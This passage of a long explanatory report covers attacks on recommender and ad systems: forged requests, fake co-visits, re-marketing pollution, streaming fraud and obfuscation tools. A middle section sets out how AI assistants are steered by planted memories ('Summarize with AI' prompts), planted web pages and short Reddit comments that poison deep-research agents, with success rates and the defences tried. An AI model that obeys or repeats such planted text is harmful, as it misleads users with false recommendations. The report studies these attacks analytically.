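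| Where the page started | Short-term context | Long-term profile |
|---|---|---|
| First page of results, below the top | 371 of 846 moved up (44%) | 851 of 4,959 moved up (17%) |
| Second or third page of results | 358 of 1,290 reached the first page (28%) | 80 of 11,020 reached the first page (under 1%) |

Most of the promoted pages moved up by only one or two places. A page in second place reached first in only 1.1 per cent of the short-term attempts and 4.3 per cent of the long-term ones. The short-term effect disappeared after four searches or ten minutes, whichever came first. Successful changes to the long-term profile lasted longer, and 72 of the 100 pages the researchers followed were still in their higher position after 60 further searches.

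They then repeated their successful attacks on ten volunteers' accounts with long search histories. About 97 per cent of the short-term attacks still worked, and 78 per cent of the long-term ones. Their description of the method instead mentions accounts built to mimic real users, so it is uncertain how real these histories were. Both figures cover only attacks that had already succeeded on empty accounts, so they don't measure the chances of promoting an arbitrary page. An honest history protected the long-term profile somewhat. It hardly protected the short-term context, as one would expect, because short-term personalization uses only the last few searches.

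Amazon was the simplest target. It chose the products on its home page based on the items recently viewed in a browser and the last search made there, so a single forged visit or search could change them. The attack got about 78 per cent of 3,200 bestsellers onto the home page. It succeeded with only 5 per cent of gift cards, and it worked less well for obscure products, which Amazon's records linked to few others. The effect was also easily lost, because the customer's next real search would replace the forged one.

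In all three cases the company is fooled about the user, because it has recorded an interest that somebody else invented. The user is misled too only if they assume the recommendations reflect their own habits. An observant Amazon customer could have noticed the error, because the site labelled each list with the part of the customer's history it came from.

Xing and colleagues called their own attacks fragile. A site can require every request to carry a code that the site issued, which a request forged by another page will lack. YouTube could also have ignored a long viewing if the signals for its start and end arrived a second apart. But a company that discards all requests from other sites also loses honest information, such as searches made through a Google box on another site. The researchers suggested that companies would have to weigh that loss against the added security, and they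 reported no fix by any of the three. Firefox began to block third-party cookies by default in 2019 and Safari in 2020, according to *Cart-ology* (Oh, Kanich and colleagues, 2022). Without those cookies, YouTube can't tell whose viewing a hidden request is meant to record, so the 2013 method should be much harder to use in those browsers.

### False links between items

An attacker who pollutes profiles has to get each victim to open a malicious page. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, avoided this on real services by poisoning the data behind item-to-item recommendations, which many sites list under headings like "People who viewed this also viewed". These lists depend on co-visits, meaning how often the same visitor opens two items. The researchers wrote a script that repeatedly opened a target item and a second item, the anchor,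 one after the other in the same session. After enough repetitions, the target appeared on the anchor's page, where every visitor could see it.

The hard part is choosing the anchors. Each co-visit counts for less when the anchor is popular, and a popular anchor already has strong links to other popular items, so displacing one of them takes many false visits. An attacker with a limited number of visits may do better with many less popular anchors. Yang and colleagues treated this choice as an optimisation problem, and where a site hid its visitor numbers, they estimated them from sales or reviews. They used one computer for three weeks. On the sites for which they give a figure, they made between 2,400 and 3,000 false co-visits every 12 hours. They chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each site.

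| Site | Result of promotion | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Each video appeared beside more than 200 others on average | The researchers avoided anchors with more than 10,000 views |
| eBay | Worked on fewer anchors, and less often, than on YouTube | eBay gave visits by registered users far more weight, so the researchers registered ten accounts |
| Amazon | Worked for some products with few sales | Once a product sold more, Amazon replaced its list with one based on purchases |
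| Yelp | Each restaurant appeared on the pages of more than 20 others on average | Only restaurants in the same city qualified, and some entries never moved, perhaps because they were paid for |
| LinkedIn | Each person appeared in about 15 more lists on average | The test covered about 1,200 people, starting from five actual users' accounts |

The YouTube anchors for each promoted video had more than 600,000 accumulated views in total, but the researchers could not measure how many people saw the promoted video or clicked on it.

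Demotion also worked, though it took more false visits, because an attacker can only remove an item from a list by pushing several others above it until it drops off the end.

The researchers then tested personal recommendations on YouTube. They created 25 accounts, had each one watch up to 100 random videos, and did not change the accounts' records afterward. As they added false co-visits elsewhere on the site, a video they had chosen entered the top ten recommendations for more of these accounts. The attacker needed to know only which videos the accounts had publicly liked or subscribed to.

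This attack deceives the companies about which items belong together. It also deceives visitors, more directly than profile pollution does, because it makes "People who viewed this also viewed" a false statement about other customers. Yang and colleagues did not attack lists based on purchases, because each false entry would have required buying something. Recommendations based on purchases are therefore harder to poison, at least when the attacker has little money and the goods are expensive.

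Yang and colleagues told the companies about the attack but did not report what the companies did. They wrote that Google's engineers had recently described a new deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and that nobody knew whether false co-visits would work on it. For sites that still use co-visits, the researchers suggested publishing view counts only as ranges. In their simulations, ranges 2,000 views wide cut the attack's reach by about 40 per cent.

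### Making visitors look valuable to advertisers

The invisible frame that gets every visitor categorized as interested in car insurance is a version of an attack that Meng and colleagues tested on DoubleClick in 2014. The website owner gains most by loading pages on topics with expensive ads, and the gain begins with the next page the visitor opens. According to Google's published index, health, business and education ads were the most expensive. Health ads cost more than five times as much as law and government ads, which were the cheapest.

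The experiment replayed real people's browsing without exposing any of them to the attack. Users of a browser extension had agreed to let the researchers record the pages they visited. The recordings covered one week of browsing by 619 people, almost 225,000 page visits. The researchers replayed these visits from machines around the world, running several copies of each person's week at the same time and from the same address. Some copies also loaded the hidden pages and one did not, so any consistent difference in their ads could be attributed to the hidden pages.

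To see which ads changed, the researchers built a website with two ad slots and sent the copies there once an hour for 50 hours. One hidden page from an advertiser that used re-marketing raised that advertiser's share of the ads from about 2 per cent to an average of 56 per cent. The raised share ranged from 22 to 74 per cent, and the paper's abstract gives the highest figure. With hidden pages from five such advertisers, the average was 88 per cent.

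Manipulation had much less effect on behavioural targeting. The researchers loaded three hidden pages from a category such as health or sports and measured that category's share of all ads. The largest rise was 12 percentage points, for shopping. Health ads rose from 23 to 31 per cent of the total.

Part of the gap between 74 and 12 is due to measurement, since the first figure is a share of all ads and the second is an increase in a share. But even the average increase for one re-marketing advertiser was about 54 points. The main cause is how the two methods use a visit. One visit is enough to put a person on a re-marketing list, whatever else is in their history, and advertisers bid aggressively for the people on it. In behavioural targeting, three hidden pages are added to a profile that already contains a week of real browsing. The person's real interests still attract bids, and many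 advertisers compete within the new category, so the website owner cannot predict whose ad will win.

Re-marketing is both valuable to advertisers and easy to fool because it can act on a single site visit. A genuine visit to one insurer's site is much better evidence of what someone may buy than a general interest in cars, so it makes sense to act on it at once.

To estimate how the attack would affect ad revenue, Meng and colleagues replayed the browsing against 19 existing websites, as though their owners had been running the attack. They could not see what advertisers paid, so they priced each ad at the average for its category in Google's index. On average, estimated revenue rose by 2.3 per cent with behavioural pollution, 29.6 per cent with re-marketing and 33.9 per cent with both. No website owner received this extra revenue, and the often-quoted 33 per cent is an estimate based on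 category prices.

The results also varied greatly between sites. Re-marketing pollution more than doubled the estimated revenue of the sports site Bleacher Report. Behavioural pollution had no effect there, because Ford supplied 83 per cent of the site's ads before the attack and 85 per cent after it. At the New Yorker, either method used alone lowered estimated revenue by about 7 per cent. The attack depended on frequent visits. On one Turkish news site, the people whose estimated value rose by more than half had typically visited more than nine times in the week, while those whose value fell had typically visited twice.

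The ad exchange is fooled, and the advertiser pays for it. Visitors see ads that have nothing to do with them, which can be unpleasant if the ads are about health.

Meng and colleagues proposed three defences. Websites could refuse to load inside another site's frame, but on average only 4.6 per cent of the popular sites they checked did so. The exchange could check that an advertiser's tracking code was running on the advertiser's own site, which DoubleClick did not do. The exchange could also wait longer before acting on a visit, but it would then respond more slowly to real interests. They reported no change by DoubleClick. Four years later, in *AdBudgetKiller*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2018) copied tracking code from shops' websites onto bare pages of their own and still received the shops' ads, so much of the industry probably still did not check where tracking code was running.

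The 2022 experiment by Oh and colleagues used the victim's email address instead. Criteo, a company that handles re-marketing for many online shops, recognises a person's phone and laptop as belonging to the same customer partly by the email addresses that shops pass on. If an attacker gives a shop someone else's email address, Criteo may treat the attacker's browser as another of that person's devices. Oh and colleagues tried to open accounts with a non-existent email address at 334 sites that used Criteo, and 279 of them opened the account without checking the address.

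In a test on the live ad network with simulated victims, the attacker's browser began to receive ads for the same product that the victim had looked at after about 15 hours. When the attacker put an item in a shopping cart, the victim's browser also began to show ads for that item, so a stranger could use the attack to embarrass or blackmail someone. The victim did not have to open a malicious page. A similar attempt through Yahoo's advertising service also linked the two browsers.

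When Criteo shows the attacker an ad based on what the victim has been shopping for, it is right about the victim's interests and wrong only about whose screen it is. The attacker can also make up an interest, and Criteo then shows the victim an ad based on it. Criteo acknowledged the attack, but some months later Oh and colleagues knew of no measure against it.

### Customers who do not exist

Kim and colleagues set out to waste an advertiser's money, as an unscrupulous competitor might. Their program created fake browsing profiles that looked like promising customers of one shop, then used them to load that shop's re-marketing ads repeatedly. The shop pays for each ad shown, so its budget runs out and real customers stop seeing its ads.

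The attacker must first find out which visitors the shop considers promising. The program tried different sequences of actions, such as opening a product page or putting an item in the cart, and checked after each one whether the shop's ads then appeared. It found a sequence that worked for 254 of 291 shops. Visiting a product page was enough for 111 of them, and visiting the front page was enough for 31. Another 79 required putting an item in the cart, and 28 required a more or less complete shopping trip. The researchers could not interpret the sequences that worked for the remaining five.

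The attack failed at 37 shops. Some did not use the data they collected, some chose their audience by location, and others waited about a week before showing any ads. This last practice was in effect the delay that Meng and colleagues suggested, and it protected those shops, at least against an attacker who needed quick results.

The researchers measured the damage on their own coffee bean shop, which had a weekly advertising budget of $150. Nine rented machines used up $142.81 of it in one hour, at a cost of $6.24. Ten machines loaded more ads (40,958 in an hour) but used up only $120.83 because the price per ad happened to be lower.

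The paper's headline figure of $155.89 drained in an hour is an extrapolation. Three real advertisers agreed to let the researchers attack them for ten minutes with one machine. In that time the machine loaded 3,134 ads from one advertiser, which would cost about $26 at an industry average price of $8.29 per thousand. Multiplying by six gives $155.89, and the same calculation gives $96.24 and $46.86 for the other two. The $142.81 figure is better evidence because Kim and colleagues could see the actual charges for their own shop.

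The ad network misclassifies a machine as a likely customer and counts its ad views as a person's, so the advertiser pays for ads that nobody sees. Like profile pollution, the attack changes which ads the network selects, but it doesn't make any real person's profile false.

A network could look for profiles with very short histories, or for too many ads going to one address. For the advertisers in the ten-minute tests, the network already cut back sharply after sending each invented customer 90 or 180 ads, but the program then created another customer. Kim and colleagues thought that networks could detect such attacks but would find it very hard to stop them. They advised advertisers to pursue only visitors who had scrolled through a page or stayed on it for some time, which would make a shop a less attractive target but not a safe one. They shared their findings with the three advertisers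 and reported no fix by an ad network.

### Streams without listeners

The largest documented case is a criminal prosecution over false play counts. On 6 October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, to 18 months in prison and ordered him to give up almost $8.1 million. He had pleaded guilty in March to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) describes how, from 2017 to 2024, he registered thousands of accounts on streaming services under invented names and used software to play songs he owned. From about 2018 he got the songs from the head of an AI music company, at one point thousands a week.

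The fraud worked because streaming services divide a pool of money according to each song's share of all plays. If real listeners account for 900 plays in a month and bots for another 100, a tenth of the pool goes to whoever owns the songs the bots played. Prosecutors said Smith's accounts on YouTube Music family plans played his songs 80.9 million times in April 2023. Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million plays on such plans that month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musician charged with wire fraud after using thousands of bots* (2024), Smith claimed in February 2024 that his music had earned $12 million from more than four billion streams since 2019. That is about 0.3 cents per stream. Your EDM's *US Musician Jailed for 18 Months Over $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors put his total earnings at over $14 million and treated more than $8 million of that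 as fraudulent.

The services already had fraud detection, and a sudden jump in one song's plays would have attracted attention, so Smith spread the plays across a huge number of songs. In an October 2018 email quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*, he asked for "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". If the plays of April 2023 had been spread evenly over 200,000 songs, each song would have had only about 400.

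The services were deceived about how many people were listening, and the money came from other musicians. Smith's lawyers argued that the harm to any one artist was negligible. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that every false stream had reduced the value of every real one in the same period. Both statements can be true, because a loss of $8 million divided among all the musicians on the largest services is small for nearly all of them. Unlike the Criteo case, this one has no single flaw to fix, because a service that pays by the play has to keep distinguishing people from software.

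Published accounts of the case do not suggest that Smith's songs reached real listeners through recommendations, and his method made that unlikely. Each song got too few plays to reach the popularity lists. In a recommender that adds up similarities between items, bots that played only Smith's songs would have linked those songs to one another, but would not have led it to recommend them to listeners who had played none of them. Bots that mixed his songs with real hits could have linked them to those hits, as the false co-visits did on YouTube. The accounts do not describe what else, if anything, the bots played.

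## Can an AI assistant's recommendations be steered by text planted for it to read?

Most of the attacks described so far forged behaviour, such as visits, ratings or plays. An attacker can instead try to change the recommendations of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot by writing a sentence and putting it where the assistant will read it.

These assistants run on language models, programs that take in text and write a continuation of it. When a user asks for a good invoicing program, the assistant's software assembles one long input for the model. It typically contains the company's own instructions $I$, notes saved from the user's earlier conversations $M$, the question $Q$, and passages $W$ from web pages that the assistant has just looked up. The model then writes an answer $y$ with probability

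$$P(y\mid I,M,Q,W).$$

The company can label the four parts and train the model to obey some and not others, but everything, including the labels, reaches the model as text. Only wording and position in the input distinguish an instruction to recommend a firm from a claim that the firm is the best or a user's remark that they like it.

An outsider can plant text in the assistant's memory of one person ($M$) or on a web page it reads ($W$). Text in memory changes only that person's answers, as profile pollution does, while text on a web page can affect anyone whose question leads the assistant to it.

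### Planted memories

Several assistants now save facts and preferences between conversations, so a user who once asked for short answers doesn't have to ask again. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to add favorable statements about themselves to these memories. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its web page that links to the visitor's own assistant, with a prompt already filled in. Along with a request to summarize the page, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives all of this as if the user had typed it, and if it saves the statement about the company, that statement can influence later conversations.

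In 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons were already available, which helps explain why the practice spread. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, Schneier (2026) compared it to search-engine optimisation, the long-established trade of getting web pages to rank higher, and expected it to become big business.

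Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the planted line, or how often a later recommendation changed. Its researchers collected the prompts from links in email traffic, so they would have missed any link that nobody emailed. They wrote that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred. In a demonstration with a fictional website, the site appeared among an assistant's saved memories after one click. This shows that an assistant can save a planted line, but not that it will then recommend the site. Microsoft's main illustration, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider after such a click, is hypothetical, although Search Engine Journal retells it as though it had happened.

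Microsoft warns that an assistant treats a planted memory as the user's own preference. By the definitions above, the assistant is fooled about the user, because the same click would have saved the same memory for someone who disliked the company. Hidden requests fooled YouTube in much the same way in 2013. But users can read a saved memory and delete it, while they would find it hard to spot a few false entries in a history of thousands of videos.

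### Planted web pages

A planted web page usually misleads an assistant about the world, not about the user. For example, the assistant may correctly identify that someone wants Mexican food but recommend a restaurant that doesn't exist.

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested this with a page about himself. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had heard an article on one's own website could be enough, so he posted one on his personal site, which has few visitors. It ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, put him first, and cited an invented championship. Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* reports that in less than 24 hours ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the claim. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, did not repeat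 it. The others sometimes added that the claim might be a joke, and they seemed to do so less after Germain added a line to the page saying it was not satire.

The test shows that one page on an obscure site can be enough to steer an assistant's answer when no other page answers the question. Nobody else had ranked journalists by their hot-dog eating, so the assistants found nothing to contradict him. The test does not show that one page could displace a well-known product with thousands of reviews, and a single test cannot give a success rate. Gizmodo later found that Google and ChatGPT had stopped repeating the claim. By then the story was famous, so the correction is weak evidence of whether either company would catch a fabrication that nobody had reported.

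Planted stories seem to do worse when other sources contradict them. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". NewsGuard had already fact-checked these stories, and published corrections like these may have helped the chatbots.

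### A short comment on Reddit

Germain had to create a page and hope that assistants would find it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies an easier method, adding a comment to a page that assistants already read. It tests deep-research agents, which turn one question into many web searches and write a report with sources. The attacker can't predict those searches but may not need to, because different searches on a topic often return the same few pages.

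The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or finding brunch, through three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post, and more than half of those were on Reddit. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

The researchers placed software between the agents and the search engine instead of posting anything online, where it could mislead real people. The software added a sentence of about 13 words to the search result for a chosen page. A normal result has a snippet of about 25 words. The added sentence promoted something invented, such as a restaurant near Austin, which Co-STORM's report then called "highly recommended". The table shows the results, in per cent, of altering one page per topic.

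| Agent | Runs in which the search returned the altered page | Reports that named the invented item | Reports that named it when the search returned the altered page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61 | 31 | 51 |
| STORM | 76 | 37 | 49 |
| OmniThink | 57 | 22 | 38 |

The middle figure is the product of the other two. For Co-STORM, $0.61\times 0.51\approx 0.31$. The overall rate was 22 to 37 per cent, which is high for one short sentence. The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 per cent as a share of all reports, but that range covers only runs in which the search returned the altered page.

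The rate also depended on the topic. When the agents retrieved an altered page, they named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model more readily discounts claims about unknown currencies. They also added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, typically 1,000 words long. The agents named the item in 30 to 53 per cent of the reports for which they had retrieved an altered thread. With three pages altered in both cases, that was 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with snippets, so the surrounding discussion gave a little protection.

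A live attack would face obstacles that the simulation left out. Moderators might delete the comment, and the search engine would have to choose the planted sentence for its snippet, a step the main test skipped. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be harder to fool.

The researchers also did not attack any commercial assistant. They only counted which sources OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products cited, although the headline of Antipov (2026), *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit"), names ChatGPT. Public posting sites supplied 12.1 per cent of the citations in Google's reports and 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's. Google's product therefore looks more exposed, although an agent can also use pages it does not cite.

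After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements said people were already planting such comments there. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, with a planted recommendation for a compound that does not exist. The search returned the planted text for 21.5 per cent of the questions, and 10 per cent of the reports named the compound.

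### Success rates after the search

Other 2026 studies report much higher success rates, mostly because they measure the effect of planted text after the model has received it. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 ways of rewriting sellers' pages to make flawed products look better, over 600 recommendation cases. Rewriting increased the rate at which a flawed product entered the recommendations by up to 83.2 percentage points. This figure assumes that the assistant has already retrieved the page.

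In Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, planted content produced exactly the attacker's answer for about 80 per cent of questions in controlled tests. The share fell to nearly one in four when the search also covered more than 100,000 clean documents. This drop suggests, as the Reddit results do, that much of the attacker's difficulty is getting the planted text in front of the model. Lasso Security, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, used an ordinary-looking website to get a false medical claim into assistants' answers. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) reports a success rate of 98 per cent "in some cases", so that figure too is a maximum, not an average.

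Assistants' answers also vary when nobody is interfering. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test by Fractl, a marketing agency, in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100 per cent of runs. In the same test, about half of the suggested brands changed when researchers repeated the question. A product that appears after someone plants a page might therefore have appeared anyway, and measuring the page's effect requires repeated runs with and without it.

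Planted text can also support a recommendation that happens to be good. Search Engine Journal relays an account that Shopify, which sells software for online shops, published dozens of lists of the best such software, ranking itself first, and that ChatGPT then recommended Shopify and cited the lists. Shopify may well suit the person who asked. But it would have ranked itself first even if its software were poor, so an answer based only on those lists fails the counterfactual test.

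### Wrong shops and planted shops

A test reported in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell manipulation from ordinary error. Podqi, which sells protection against counterfeits, and Gauge, an AI-search company, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity scripted shopping questions about 151 brands. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that a risky website appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 per cent recommended shopping there, 34 per cent mentioned it without comment and 9 per cent warned against it. About one in twenty of all 6,795 answers therefore recommended a risky site.

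unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that of the 718 web domains Podqi flagged as "risky", 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead. Someone could re-register a dead address and use it for fraud, but until then an assistant that suggests it is merely out of date. Since one domain can appear in many answers, these counts do not show how many answers contained a fake shop.

Podqi has a commercial interest in the result, and its scripted questions do not show how often ordinary shoppers see such sites. The comparisons within the test are more informative. Questions about a brand's regional shops or international delivery produced risky sites in 16 per cent of answers, the highest rate of any question type. According to ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini*, risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for lesser-known ones. Some answers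 named a regional shop for a brand that had none of its own in that country. As with the hot-dog ranking, these questions have few good pages to contradict a bad one.

An assistant that repeats a fake shop's claim to be a brand's official store has been fooled, even if the shop's owner wrote the claim only for human shoppers. But an assistant can also be wrong without being fooled. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the search-marketing company Ahrefs asked assistants leading questions about an invented brand, Xarumei. Perplexity failed about 40 per cent of them, partly because it confused the name with that of the phone maker Xiaomi, an error nobody had planted on a web page.

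The evidence that anyone has deliberately planted material to steer shopping answers is weaker than the headlines suggest. TechSpot reports that in June 2026 Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found links to cloned websites of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm in ChatGPT's shopping results. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) quotes Ask Silver's Anna Jones as suspecting that someone "might have" poisoned the data behind the answers. To confirm this, an investigator would have to show where ChatGPT found the links and that somebody had put them there to influence it.

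### What the defences can do

Microsoft's first line of defence is to separate the user's instructions from outside content, so that the model reads a web page without following commands in it. Microsoft also blocks prompts that match known malicious patterns. Separation should help against a command hidden in a document. It is less useful against a "Summarize with AI" link, which puts the command in the user's own input box, unless the software keeps track of where that text came from. It does not stop a false claim that contains no command, as in Germain's article and the planted Reddit comments. Microsoft has published no figures on how well its safeguards work.

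Users who can see an assistant's saved memories can find and remove a planted line. Microsoft advises them to check these memories and delete any they do not recognise. However, users have to think to look, and a note that some website is a trusted source may not seem out of place. Microsoft doesn't report how many people check.

For web content, Zhang and colleagues tested several filters. The simplest blocked eight sites where the public can post, which removes both planted and honest comments on those sites. A forum comment can lead an agent to a good restaurant that no newspaper has reviewed, or to one that doesn't exist. The researchers claim in their abstract that blocking makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score mainly reflects how well the model writes and misses the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible,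 but they did not measure how much of that value was lost.

Filters that look for odd text did badly. Earlier attacks on language models often used garbled strings of words, which a program can detect because they are improbable as English. The planted comments were slightly more fluent than real ones, so such a filter would tend to discard real comments instead. The researchers also compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question, and found the two more alike than clean reports on different questions within a topic. They concluded that checking the finished report does not work. This comparison is weak because reports on the same question should be more alike. Two clean reports on one question would have been a better baseline. Even so, a real user would not have a clean report to compare with.

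A second model could check each search result before the agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking only pages written by the public would increase model calls by 7 to 11 per cent, but they did not test how many planted comments this would catch. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes a related method, in which the model labels each result as usable, usable only as a fallback, or to be ignored, and then chooses its citations.

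Website owners and platforms can also act against planted text at its source. According to Antipov, Reddit told reporters that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove that a person is behind them. Google has reworded its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google says the change only clarifies rules it already enforced. The rules do not bind other companies' assistants, and PPC Land notes that Google has often announced a spam rule well before it could detect violations on a large scale. Google's March 2026 spam update reached every country and language in less than 20 hours, but Google did not disclose what kind of spam it targeted.

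## Can people give a system a false picture of themselves?

People can also plant false information about themselves, which is called obfuscation. Dino Leon did this by hand when he fed his TiVo programmes he didn't care for, and software can do it continuously. The Schneier on Security post *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool* (2019) relays an essay that suggests such tools on the grounds that opting out of surveillance is futile. One of the essay's examples is Go Rando, a browser extension that picks a user's emotional reactions on Facebook at random.

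The main aims of obfuscation are privacy, protest and raising advertisers' costs. Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum, who helped create the best-known tools, pursue all three. Their *Engineering Privacy and Protest* (2017) describes privacy as a collective good, like clean air. An ad blocker protects only the person who installs it, but false data might make everyone's records less valuable to the companies that collect them. The aims can conflict because a protest has to be noticed, while false activity protects someone only if the company mistakes it for real activity.

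### Random searches and automatic clicks

TrackMeNot, a browser extension, keeps sending invented queries to a search engine to make the user's real ones harder to pick out. Users can restrict the topics, for example to avoid odd queries that could cause trouble at work. *Your Interests According to Google* (Degeling and Herrmann, 2016) reports that TrackMeNot's developers later tried to make the queries less obviously artificial.

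Howe, Nissenbaum and Mushon Zer-Aviv launched AdNauseam in 2014. It hides ads like an ordinary ad blocker, then sends a click for each hidden ad, or for a share of them that the user chooses. It does not run the code that comes back, because some ads carry malware. This makes it less effective, since some ad networks reply to a click with a short script and count the click only if the script runs.

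AdNauseam has a setting for the share of ads it clicks, which balances protest against concealment. Clicking every ad makes the user's objection plain, but an ad network can then easily spot the user and discard the clicks. A lower rate should be harder to detect, though Howe and Nissenbaum acknowledge that this needs evidence.

In January 2017 Google banned AdNauseam from the Chrome Web Store. Google told the developers that an extension must have a single clear purpose, and later that one extension should not both block and hide ads. Howe and Nissenbaum found this explanation hard to believe, because most ad blockers do both and Google had not banned them. The developers complained on the CITP Blog that Google had also stopped people from installing the tool by hand, which locked existing users out of their saved data. According to *The ad blocker that fights back* (2025), people could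 install it by hand on Chrome again by November 2025, but it did not click on ads consistently.

### Did Google count the clicks?

In January 2021, MIT Technology Review and Nissenbaum tested AdNauseam with two accounts they controlled, one for an advertiser and one for a website showing Google's ads. Google charged the advertiser's account for AdNauseam's clicks in browsers that people were using and in three of four browsers run by software. The website's account earned $100. Input reported that Google failed to filter most of the clicks, despite claiming that it can spot false ones.

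Google says it uses more than a hundred algorithms to detect invalid clicks. It says it tries to catch them before billing and credits advertisers for those it finds later "when appropriate and possible". A charge is therefore not always final, but the test shows that AdNauseam's clicks could get through Google's filter before billing.

That filter may have changed since. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 550 million clicks on shopping ads from late 2025. Google had classed as invalid nearly one in five clicks on its Display Network, which places ads on other companies' sites, and most of these did not appear to be fraudulent. Google has also added defences that use language models. The same site's *Google Ads Touts New AI To Reduce Invalid Traffic* describes them as finding ad placements that generate invalid clicks,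 not individual users who do. Neither report shows how many of AdNauseam's clicks Google would catch today.

The 2021 test also does not show whether the clicks misled Google about anyone, since Google could bill an advertiser for a click and still ignore it when estimating the user's interests. Howe and Nissenbaum had written that they needed evidence that networks registered the decoy clicks and evidence that the clicks changed users' profiles, and the test provided only the first kind.

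### Adding false interests and hiding true ones

A profile can be wrong because it includes false interests or because it leaves out true ones. Precision is the share of listed interests that are true, and recall is the share of true interests that are listed. Suppose a woman has ten interests and an ad company's profile of her lists all ten. She installs a tool that adds eight false ones. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{10}{10+8}\approx 56\%,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{10}{10}=100\%.$$

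The company is now fooled about eight interests, but it still has all the true information about her. If she wanted to keep an illness private, the tool has not removed it from her file.

It may still have made the illness less certain. Suppose there are 200 possible interests, everyone has ten, and the tool picks eight false ones at random from the other 190. If one user in 100 has the illness, then among 10,000 users of the tool, 100 profiles list it correctly. About 4 per cent of the other 9,900 profiles, or about 417, list it by chance. A company that inferred the illness from a profile would be right only about one time in five. For an interest that half of all users have, such as football, it would be right 96 per cent of the time. Random noise therefore hides unusual interests well but barely hides common ones.

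Hiding a true interest completely is harder. In a recommender that adds up similarities, a fake visit raises the scores of some items and usually lowers none. A true interest disappears only if other interests push it off a list of limited length, or if the system gives more weight to recent visits.

Degeling and Herrmann tried to change the interest profiles that Google displayed at the time to people who were not logged in. They had an automated browser open the links that each of 506 Reddit users had posted, about 100 per user on average. Google assigned each simulated user about 16 interests, which fell into roughly eight of its 24 main categories. The researchers estimated which categories were least likely for each user and added pages intended to trigger them. The "observed" method used pages that had triggered the category when visited alone, while the "estimated" method used probabilities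 calculated from all the browsing. They also repeated the original browsing three months later without the added pages.

| Pages added | Main categories in the profile | New | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeat after three months) | 7.38 | 1.29 | 1.84 |
| 25 random | 7.41 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| 25 chosen by the observed method | 7.60 | 2.29 | 1.65 |
| 25 chosen by the estimated method | 7.31 | 2.11 | 1.78 |
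| 50 chosen by the observed method | 7.97 | 2.67 | 1.64 |

When the researchers added fake visits to 25 pages chosen by the observed method, a profile gained one more new category than when they only repeated the browsing. No method removed more categories than repeating the browsing did, so there is no sign that the fake visits hid anything.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight because its columns are inconsistent. In every row with added pages, profiles gained more categories than they lost, yet ended up smaller than the original average of 8.25. A more reliable finding is that the profiles changed a lot without any obfuscation, overlapping by only 58 per cent after three months. Many of the links led to news sites, whose content changes, but even simultaneous visits to the front page of Wired, a technology magazine, produced slightly different interests. Any test of obfuscation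 therefore has to separate the tool's effect from this ordinary variation.

### Learning which fake visits work

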